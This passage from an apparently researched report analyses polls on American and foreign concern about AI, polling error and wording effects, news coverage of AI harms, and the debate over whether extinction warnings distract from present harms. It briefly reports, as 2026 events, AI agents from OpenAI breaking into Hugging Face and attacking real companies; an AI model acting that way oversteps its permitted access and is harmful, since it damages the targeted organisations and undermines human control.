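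People also weigh evidence, which is hard to describe as catching an idea. Forecasters who read METR's report on Anthropic in November moved their predicted dates by different amounts, depending on how far they trusted its method, and some argued that it supported one conclusion but not another. Lambert read the same post as everyone else in September and judged its writer sincere, but still disagreed with him about extinction.

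When Kulveit explains why ideas spread, he deliberately ignores whether they are true. Other people mistakenly use similar explanations to dismiss beliefs. One critic quoted by Townhall traced Coxon's views to an "EA cult" (EA stands for effective altruism), and Lambert says people at the leading laboratories work with "a religious energy". Even if both descriptions are accurate, AI might still be as dangerous as Coxon says.

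## How far has public opinion moved, and did AI progress move it?

American concern about AI jumped in 2023 and has hardly risen since. That summer, 52 per cent of adults told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and the figure was the same in June 2026. Within that steady total, Democrats and young people became more worried while Republicans became less so. Pew finished the 2026 survey two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and ten weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so neither event could have affected the results.

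### Polls from September 2026

Three polls from the second half of September, after Coxon's resignation, found that many Americans were uneasy about the speed of AI development. AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). More Democrats (76 per cent) than Republicans (54 per cent) thought it was developing too quickly.

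Reuters and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,277 adults a more direct question in a poll that ended on 20 September. Fifty-five per cent said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 per cent said it would be a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Almost a third were unsure or did not answer.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults conducted from 16 to 18 September. Respondents wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which it can do while slowing down only if China slows down too.

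We can't tell whether the public became more or less cautious by comparing these numbers with polls from 2023, because thinking that AI is moving too fast, welcoming a slowdown and wanting a ban are different opinions. In September 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,118 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, and 63 per cent of voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, as Vox reported. The Sentience Institute, a non-profit that studies attitudes to digital minds, also found 63 per cent support for banning smarter-than-human AI in its 2023 survey.

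Comparing polls from different pollsters can mislead, even when they cover the same subject. A Fox News poll in January 2026 found that 59 per cent of voters thought AI was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May, YouGov (2026) put the figure for all adults at 71 per cent. The differences between these two polls and AP-NORC's are more likely to come from whom the pollsters reached and how they worded the question than from Americans becoming calmer about the pace of AI over a summer in which AI agents attacked real companies. The May figure does show that most adults already thought AI was moving too fast before those attacks.

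### A three-point rise that may be chance

Reuters/Ipsos also found that 39 per cent of respondents thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August and the highest since the question first appeared in March.

A poll of 1,277 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, meaning that 95 per cent of such polls would land within 3 points of the true figure. When we compare two polls, either can be wrong, and they can be wrong in opposite directions. If the August sample was about the same size, the margin of error for the change is

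1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.038,

or just under 4 points. The reported rise was 3 points. Even if opinion had not moved at all, about one pair of polls in nine would differ by that much. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because pollsters give some respondents extra weight to make the sample resemble the country.

The figure being the highest since March is weak evidence that opinion changed. If Ipsos had asked six times while opinion stayed the same, the latest figure would still have a one-in-six chance of being the highest.

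Opinion may still have moved between the two polls, which are consistent with anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of nearly 7. Coxon's resignation and the companies' calls to slow down happened in that period, so they may have shifted general opinion of AI by several points or not at all.

### Questions that pollsters repeated

The most reliable evidence of a change in opinion comes from asking people the same question in the same way for years. Our World in Data points out that such data on AI are rare, but three American survey series go back to 2023 or earlier.

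Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives yearly results for the question of whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports answers from a survey with Bentley University on whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023 how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", then repeated the question with samples of roughly 1,100 to 2,000.

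| Year | More concerned than excited (Pew) | AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 40% | 46% in April, 43% in November |
| 2024 | 51% | – | 36% in December |
| 2025 | 50% | 31% | 37% in March, 43% in June |
| 2026 | 52% | 39% | 45% in April |

Pew's 14-point jump came between December 2022, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old, and August 2023. It is far too large to be chance. After that, Pew's figure barely moved, while the other two measures fell and recovered. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* covers the low point of the extinction series, in December 2024, just before Donald Trump returned to office. YouGov (2025) found that by June 2025 concern had returned to its November 2023 level (YouGov, 2023). So the public also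 retreated, though less than politicians and companies did, and its concern began to recover several months before GPT-5 came out.

Shorter survey series also suggest that opinion grew more negative in early 2025. The share of Americans who told YouGov that AI's effects on society would be negative rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025, and was 46 per cent in spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026). Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55 per cent of adults in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 per cent in April 2025. The share who expected more good fell by only 4 points, while the share with no answer fell by 7. Much of the change may therefore have come from people forming an opinion for the first time.

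Opinion shifted more within some groups than in the population as a whole. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited fell from 59 to 49 per cent among Republicans and rose from 46 to 56 per cent among Democrats. Concern rose by 18 points among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but hardly changed among moderates in either party.

Age matters nearly as much. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) found that 55 per cent of adults under 30 were mainly concerned about AI, up from 42 per cent in 2023. Among people aged 50 to 64 the figure fell from 59 to 47 per cent, so the younger group is now the more concerned of the two. Gallup also found growing concern among young people, with 47 per cent saying that AI does more harm than good, up from 30 per cent in 2023.

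### Why two polls can differ by 28 points

In April 2026, 45 per cent of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. In September, 73 per cent told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about AI and human survival. The difference probably doesn't mean that fear of extinction rose sharply over the summer.

The wording explains much of the gap. Quinnipiac asked about the concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", which is much easier to share than the concern that AI "will cause" the end of humanity. Voters answered a similarly cautious question in much the same way three years earlier. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports that 75 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans in an August YouGov survey thought AI could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race. About three-quarters of people accept the weaker claim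 and a little under half accept the stronger one, and there is no good evidence that either figure was higher in 2026 than in 2023.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the 73 per cent to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That may go slightly too far. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* pointed out that some people will answer "how concerned are you" according to how likely they think the outcome is, and others according to how bad it would be. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in ten thousand can sincerely say she is very concerned about it.

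The answer options also affect the results. In March 2026 YouGov (2026) let people say that AI's effects on society would be equally positive and negative. With that option, 47 per cent expected mostly or entirely negative effects and 16 per cent expected mostly or entirely positive ones. A month later, when the middle option was "neither positive nor negative", 46 per cent were negative and 31 per cent were positive. The negative share barely changed while the positive share almost doubled, so many of AI's supporters seem to hold their view weakly. Roser compared five surveys and found more negative than positive answers in every one, whatever the options, so the direction of opinion is much more certain than its strength.

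People also tend to agree with a worry when a pollster suggests it and agreeing requires nothing of them. In April 2023, YouGov found that more Americans were concerned about each of at least four other possible causes of human extinction than about AI. In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Few people would likely oppose that goal, so the result is weak evidence of what the public would give up for it.

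Questions that force a choice are more informative, but they give sponsors more influence because a sponsor can choose the trade-off that suits its case. The AI Policy Institute tested five versions of the argument that America must stay ahead of China, and most respondents rejected each one. In one version, 67 per cent wanted to limit how powerful AI models could become even if American companies fell behind, and 14 per cent disagreed. CBS found that most Americans wanted to develop AI faster than China. Both results can be accurate, since the institute described falling behind as a consequence of safety measures and CBS asked about competitiveness. Reuters/Ipsos, which has no obvious stake in the outcome, found that 73 per cent thought safe and responsible development was more important than staying ahead and 23 per cent thought the opposite, so the institute's finding was not just a product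 of its sponsorship.

Finally, Pew and Gallup invite people at random, but anyone can sign up for YouGov's panel. Roser leaves out such opt-in polls because they can go badly wrong. In one, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew asked a random sample, 3 per cent did. This is a good reason to distrust the exact level of concern about extinction in YouGov's series. The trend is more reliable, because an error that stays the same from year to year doesn't affect the change between years.

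### Concern without salience

The clearest measurement of the gap between how many voters worry about AI and how many treat it as a priority comes from just before the summer's incidents. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. While 27 per cent said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. At least 21 per cent therefore thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

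The magazine's title for this result, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), is a little unfair. Voters may care about extinction but see no candidate who could do anything about it. Some people probably also say extinction is likely the way they say the country is getting worse, without making any plans around it.

Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's polling, argues that a theoretical danger can become a political one very quickly. He compares it with ending the constitutional right to abortion, which was unpopular before 2022, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it.

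Attention had grown by September, when 69 per cent of people told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. That is high even if some were exaggerating. But people who follow a story may not vote on it, and no earlier poll had asked a comparable question. The evidence that the issue became more salient in 2026 comes more from what people did, such as sharing Coxon's post and turning up to oppose data centres, than from repeated poll questions.

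Voters who cared about AI also had no obvious party to choose. In AP-NORC's poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

### Britain and other countries

British opinion has become more favourable to regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, found that 72 per cent of people in late 2024 said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent about two years earlier. American concern about extinction was falling over the same period.

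Britons' views of AI are closer to Americans' than to those of their European neighbours, according to YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*. Germans stand out as hopeful. On AI's effect on fighting crime, optimists outnumbered pessimists by 39 percentage points in Germany and by no more than 14 in any other country surveyed. People in every country surveyed were pessimistic about AI's effect on peace, democracy and the news.

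*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports on a Pew survey in 37 countries that found a mixture of concern and excitement about AI, along with pessimism about jobs and inequality. The previous year, Pew had asked people in 25 countries the question about concern and excitement that it asks in the United States. Half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans, and Britain was in between. South Koreans can use the same models as Americans and read about the same benchmarks, so AI's capabilities alone can't explain why half of Americans are mainly concerned.

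### What could have moved opinion

Progress in AI is the best explanation for the 2023 jump in concern. Pew's figure was nearly flat in the year before ChatGPT's effects could show, then rose by 14 points in about eight months. But ChatGPT, the news coverage and the warnings reached the public at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Elite statements can explain only part of the rise. YouGov found 46 per cent concerned about extinction on 3 April, twelve days after the date on the pause letter but eight weeks before the heads of the leading companies signed the statement on extinction. In November, after that statement and the Bletchley summit, the figure was 43 per cent. The statement changed what politicians would say, but it doesn't seem to have made the public more afraid.

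After 2023, improvements in AI capabilities explain much less of the change in opinion. Models kept getting better through 2024, while concern fell in two of the three series. Most people had also noticed less of the improvement than a reader of METR's graph might expect. Gallup found that between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who think AI is worse than people fell by only 7 points for driving and 5 points for medical advice. People still considered AI worse than humans on every task that Gallup asked about in both years. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 39 per cent thought AI was worse than professionals at scientific research and 26 per cent thought it was better. But a slight majority told Quinnipiac University (2026) in March that AI was developing faster than they had expected. So people sensed that AI was improving quickly without knowing much detail, and they may have got that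 impression more from the news than from using AI products.

Using AI doesn't clearly make people more worried, either. In June 2025, 51 per cent of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society, about twice the share among Americans generally. Yet both AI use and negative opinion of AI grew over the following year. Some people may have tried AI and disliked it, while others may have used it because their employer or school expected them to.

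Fear of job losses fits the pattern of the last two years better. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58 to 75 per cent, and the share of under-30s from 61 to 73 per cent. General concern about AI also grew in both groups. Among Republicans, who became less concerned, expectations about jobs hardly changed. In the CBS poll, individuals who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

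The link could run the other way, though. Someone who dislikes AI for any reason will probably give gloomier answers about everything, including jobs. Most workers also don't seem to be worried about their own jobs. In YouGov's surveys, 35 per cent of workers were worried in July 2023 about AI costing them their job or hours, and 36 per cent were in April 2026. Between August 2024 and June 2025, while fear of extinction was rising again, the share of workers who expected AI to shrink their industry fell from 48 to 31 per cent. Worry about unemployment can't have caused the rise in worry about extinction if the two moved in opposite directions.

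Few Americans connected AI with their electricity bills in 2023, when concern about AI rose the most. Bills became part of the debate later. In a poll that RealClearPolling described in February 2026, 29 per cent of people named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, and 21 per cent named job losses. Concern about electricity costs helps to explain why people object to data centres near them.

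It is harder to tell when Americans came to distrust AI companies. The share who told Quinnipiac that the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37 to 47 per cent in the year to March 2026. Gallup found a shift towards trust over a longer period. Only 27 per cent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly in 2026, but that was more than in 2023 or 2024. Distrust may well make people receptive to bad news about AI without having grown itself.

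Democrats and Republicans were watching the same technology, so neither its capabilities nor incidents involving it can explain why the two parties swapped places. Politics is the obvious candidate. From January 2025 the president was a Republican who wanted AI built quickly, and the heads of several large technology companies had seats at his inauguration. Liberals and conservatives could both have come to see AI as a Republican project. The timing only partly supports this explanation, because Republican concern had already fallen by 4 points in 2024, before Trump took office. The gap may have widened further since the summer. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a poll from 18 to 21 September 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans said that the risks of AI were very serious.

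The incidents of 2026 came too late to explain most of the changes in these series. The latest figures from Pew, Gallup and YouGov's extinction question all predate the Hugging Face break-in. If concern jumps in the next round, the incidents will be only one of several possible causes.

A survey experiment could separate some of these causes. Researchers would show one random group a report of the break-in, another a report of AI's success in mathematics and a third something unrelated, then ask all three the same questions. Few studies have done anything similar. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI and found that about one in eight used a survey experiment, and that almost none of the empirical studies covered AI of human-level generality. An experiment like this would also miss part of what happened in 2026, because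 reading one article in a survey is a much weaker influence than hearing about AI from friends, employers and candidates for months.

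## What do news media say about AI risk, and does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Most news coverage of AI is not about extinction. In the largest recent comparison, harms to society, breaches of people's rights and dangerous content all got more space than extinction, and many articles about AI mention no harm. The detailed counts stop before the summer of 2026, so they can't show how the break-in at Hugging Face or Jacob Coxon's resignation changed coverage. But they help test the old complaint that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harms AI already causes.

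### How researchers count

The choice of outlets can decide the result of a content analysis. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) point out in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media’s Narratives on AI* that six of the most comprehensive studies from before ChatGPT drew mainly on *The New York Times*, although most people get their news from free websites. They instead chose 18 of the most visited English-language news sites without a paywall, including the BBC, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. Their sample is closer to what ordinary readers see, but it leaves out some of the papers that politicians read.

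Researchers then code the text, which means sorting each article or sentence into categories. Ryazanov and colleagues had 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, too many to read, so they used a program to label the situation each sentence described. For example, it labelled the word "warning" as an act of warning with a speaker and a topic. They counted the labels connected with danger, and two people read 400 of the sentences with those labels to identify the danger.

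The two readers agreed more than 75 per cent of the time, but some of that agreement could be chance. If two readers had only two labels and each called 65 per cent of sentences "dangerous" at random, they would agree on 0.65² + 0.35², or about 54 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the readers achieved. In this example, 75 per cent agreement gives a kappa of about 0.45, which is only moderate. The real readers chose from three main labels, which makes chance agreement less likely.

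In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise the harms in each news article and sort them into seven categories from a list compiled at MIT. They checked the model against 300 harms sorted by hand, and it scored 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both wrong and missed labels. The model's labels therefore matched the human ones closely, though this doesn't show that the seven categories were the right ones.

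### From optimism to alarm

Most studies from before ChatGPT found that news coverage of AI was positive overall. Fast and Horvitz found more optimism than pessimism in *The New York Times* throughout the three decades to 2016, even as worry about loss of control grew.

Ryazanov and colleagues compared news coverage in the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months after. The news sites they studied published 132 articles about AI a month before the release and 842 a month after it. The share of articles that mentioned danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Among the sentences about danger that were reviewed by hand, about a third described AI as the source of the danger before the release, and about two-thirds did afterwards.

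Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as email fraud and cheating in exams. The share of these sentences that mentioned a vague threat, without explaining what AI would do, also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 per cent by one reader's count and from 16 to 30.5 per cent by the other's. Some of these were surely about extinction, but a phrase like "the dangers of AI" could also refer to many other harms. The articles end on 31 May 2023, the day after the statement on extinction risk, so they cover the pause letter but almost none of the reaction to the statement.

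Other studies disagree about how alarmist the news is. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 that found many were sensational and focused on warnings. But the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that several studies found coverage was led by the industry and "anything but dominated by negative angles". *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) examined three leading American daily newspapers and found that their tone was cautious and that they wrote more about current effects than speculative futures. Their tone was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were those who developed or sold it.

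These findings conflict less than they seem to, because headlines are more dramatic than the articles under them, and an AI executive who warns of catastrophe counts as both an alarming voice and an industry one. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, which describes another study of three newspapers, reports that all three commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate impacts. Readers could take such a comparison as a warning or as praise for the product.

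### Countries and political leanings

Allaham and colleagues found 12,385 articles describing harm from AI in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Economic, social and environmental harms were the most common subject in South Africa (44.6 per cent of articles) and the United States (37.3 per cent). Malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, was the most common in Britain, Australia, India and Israel.

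They also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. The table shows the share of articles about AI harms that covered each subject. It omits outlets nearer the centre.

| Subject | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
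| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-leaning ones, but the two sides had quite different complaints. Many of the right-leaning stories were about AI being biased against conservatives, or about Google's Gemini drawing America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against black applicants and other people of colour, and about police who wrongly arrested a heavily pregnant woman after a facial recognition error.

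In articles about the safety of AI systems themselves, left-leaning outlets tended to write about chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets tended to write about extinction and loss of control. This is a little surprising because Democrats are now the more worried party. But only about 460 of the American articles (5.8 per cent) came from right-leaning outlets, so a few websites could have produced the pattern.

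### How much of the coverage is about extinction?

None of these studies gives an exact share for extinction and loss of control, but the six-country study's figures provide a rough upper limit for loss of control. Twenty per cent of its American articles about harm covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, a category that includes loss of control but also chatbots breaking their own rules. Across all six countries, about 40 per cent of AI articles described any harm. If that was also true of the American articles, the whole category appeared in about 8 per cent of American articles about AI (0.20 × 0.40). Loss of control must have appeared in fewer, though some stories about catastrophe, such as those about AI-designed weapons, would count as malicious use instead.

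*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 42,853 articles from 27 countries and has a separate category for extinction. That category, existential risk, ranked fifth of six, ahead of only environmental risk.

Many news stories could mention extinction even if only a small share of AI coverage does. Simon's *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* found that about 10 per cent of stories in more than 1,600 English-language outlets mentioned AI between January 2025 and June 2026, compared with about 2 per cent for climate change. If one in twenty of those AI stories mentioned extinction, there would be about a quarter as many stories mentioning extinction as mentioning climate change.

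Hardly any of this research covers the events of 2026. Anthis and colleagues published their study of newspapers, social media and interviews in October 2026, but their data end in 2024. They identify three main debates: whether to speed up or slow down AI, how developers should build it, and whether it has anything like a mind. They aimed to develop a theory of how people make sense of AI, so their study is a better guide to what the debates are than to how much attention each one gets.

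*Perceptions of AI* (2026), by the commercial media-monitoring firm Carma, covers 6,006 articles from January to June 2026, so it ends just before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reported incidents into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks how attention moves between them. According to the OECD, incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The monitor behind the report listed about 19,000 cases in November 2026 and was still adding more, but it counts events, so it would miss most arguments about extinction. The share of coverage about extinction almost certainly rose after Coxon's resignation, but nobody seems to have published a measurement.

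### The charge of distraction

The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from real problems is older than ChatGPT. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made a version of it in *Nature* in 2016. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that stories about superintelligence, while important, might distract from pressing current issues. *Big bang, low bar* quotes *Nature*'s editors, who in June 2023 urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Morris (2026), in *VET*, argues that stories of doom may take attention from questions that matter more to most people, such as how AI affects their health and relationships.

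AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decision-making, goes further than these critics, whose arguments don't require anyone to be dishonest. Its head of journalism, Kayser-Bril (2026), compares AI companies with the tobacco industry in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence about smoking by asking for more research. They kept regulation away by sowing doubt about a present harm, and he says AI executives do it by exaggerating a future one. He argues that this makes present harms look small and suggests that only the people who build such powerful machines can control them.

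Kayser-Bril points out that executives including Elon Musk called for a moratorium in March 2023, but none of them observed it. At the time, politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. Kayser-Bril thinks Musk had used the same trick in 2013, when he promoted his imaginary "hyperloop" transport system to block a Californian high-speed railway. He also notes that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. Yet in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen repeated the companies' warning, praised their voluntary rules seconds later, and within months was pushing to weaken the AI Act.

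The sequence is suggestive, but some of the evidence is weak. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic never signed the moratorium letter, so they didn't break a pledge. The White House's main AI report of 2016 did mention the possibility that superintelligent machines would leave humans "extinct at worst", though it advised that such worries should have little influence on current policy. The tobacco comparison is also weak, because lawsuits uncovered internal documents in which tobacco companies discussed their strategy, and Kayser-Bril cites nothing similar from AI companies. He accepts that there was probably no secret meeting, and thinks executives simply noticed that the story worked and pushed it.

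Later events are a bigger problem for his argument. In November 2025, the European Commission formally proposed to delay and loosen parts of the AI Act, and justified this mainly as a way to reduce costs for business. By then Sam Altman had stopped making catastrophe his main message, and American officials were talking about beating China. If warnings of extinction were the industry's best defence against regulation, it is odd that they were scarce in the year when governments retreated most from regulation.

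In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch give a better argument for why the risk of superintelligence suits companies, whatever their intentions. They argue that it doesn't threaten current profits, because companies will either keep control of AI and go on making money, or lose control, in which case money will no longer matter. A rule against biased hiring software, however, would cost them money this year. A company can therefore fund research on superintelligence and look responsible while carrying on as before.

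This shows that companies have a motive, but not that their warnings had the effect critics describe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the critics' argument into steps that each need evidence. One step is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, but ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk. Another is that more hype means less attention to present harms. This doesn't follow, because a company with a popular product has more reason to worry about harms that could damage its brand.

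### What happens when people read about extinction

The best test so far comes from two University of Zurich political scientists, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

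The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI threatening humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

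The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's ability to cause extinction by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. But they did not make people less worried about AI's ability to cause immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's ability to cause these harms also rose, by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

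One result in the second experiment did suggest distraction: people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would probably look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The third experiment repeated the question with more people and found a rise of 0.11 points, which chance could easily explain. The published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points for that change, so any distraction was probably slight.

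People on both sides have drawn stronger conclusions from these results than they support. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Her participants read a few headlines and answered straight away, while the public has been hearing about AI for years. They also rated each danger separately, so they could rate them all highly, whereas a minister with one bill to introduce or an editor with one front page has to choose between them.

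*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, also says that the experiments count against the idea that talk of extinction simply distracts individuals from present harms. But they don't settle how it affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Nor do they test lobbying, which a survey of newspaper readers could not detect. In June 2023, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to keep its general-purpose models out of the AI Act's strictest category while Altman was touring the world and calling for regulation.

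### Money, laws and news space

The best-known groups that work on AI's present harms did not find it harder to raise money after the spring of 2023, which is evidence against the idea that talk of extinction crowded out those harms. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI that focused largely on present harms.

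Müller and Spielkamp point to the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety research. That is a large sum from a single donor, but the foundation has roots in effective altruism and might otherwise have spent the money on pandemics or malaria. The stronger complaint is about influence, since the foundation's money also pays for people. They note that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

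Politicians also kept dealing with present harms. President Biden's 2023 order covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses alongside the reporting rule for giant training runs. In May 2025, Congress made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent. It had passed nothing about superintelligence by then. The Bletchley summit better supports the claim that talk of extinction crowds out present harms. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with dangers from frontier models, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers replied that other international bodies were already working on those subjects.

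*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that fear of extinction reflects the priorities of rich countries, while people in places such as Kenya had lived through misinformation campaigns before chatbots arrived. American and British debates often miss this complaint. The paper also reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. Some British legislators therefore shared the critics' concern, but their warning does not show that policymakers had been distracted.

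We can also look for crowding out in the news itself. In the sentences that the two readers coded for Ryazanov and colleagues, vague threats took up more space after ChatGPT. Subtracting these from all the sentences in which AI was a source of danger leaves those about specific dangers. Their share also rose, from about 22 to 36 per cent by one reader's count and from 15 to 37 per cent by the other's. Meanwhile, the number of articles grew sixfold. Discrimination, for example, might still have got even more coverage without the talk of doom, and counting articles can't rule that out.

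This evidence makes it unlikely that talk of extinction greatly reduced concern about present harms or the money and laws devoted to them. Such talk may still have had a smaller effect when time was short, such as at a two-day summit.

### Do warnings sell AI?

The suspicion that warnings are advertising is easier to test on Anthropic alone, because it has done the most to present itself as cautious. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation and Anthropic’s ‘good guy’ play isn’t changing* covers 12,000 articles from 2025 and finds that Anthropic got 4 per cent of the coverage of AI companies, while OpenAI got 22 per cent. Anthropic's Dario Amodei got 4 per cent of the coverage of AI leaders, while OpenAI's Sam Altman got a third. Anthropic's caution also didn't win it much more favourable coverage than its rivals got.

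So if the warnings were meant to get Anthropic into the newspapers, they worked badly in 2025. But a reputation for safety may still matter to a bank choosing an AI supplier or a researcher choosing an employer, and Carma didn't measure either effect. Its figures also predate Claude Mythos Preview, which became famous in 2026 largely because Anthropic said it was too dangerous to release. Warnings can attract customers and also be sincere and true, so we can't decide whether to believe them by checking whether they work as marketing.

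### Can the two camps work together?

Some researchers reply that concern about present harms need not compete with concern about extinction, because the two have common causes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present effects on politics and society can make other catastrophes more likely. For example, a country whose citizens no longer agree on basic facts will find it harder to respond to a pandemic or avoid a war. On this view, working on misinformation is one way to work on existential risk.

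*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) finds considerable agreement between people worried about extinction and their critics. Both groups worry about competition between companies and about how rarely anyone holds those companies to account. Both want regulation and think companies should assess a system's effects before releasing it. They mainly disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control, and this leads to many of their other disputes, including how to divide money and whether the other side is acting in good faith. Their values also tend to differ. People worried about extinction often want to help the greatest number, including future generations, while their critics put people who are already disadvantaged first.

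Müller and Spielkamp accept that the two kinds of work could inform each other in theory, but they think longtermism makes this impossible in practice. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions. On this view, if extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, even a 1 per cent chance of it outweighs any harm to people alive today. A longtermist can cooperate with a campaigner against biased software but can never treat her cause as equally important. They add that the 1 per cent figure is a personal judgement, though it looks like a measurement.

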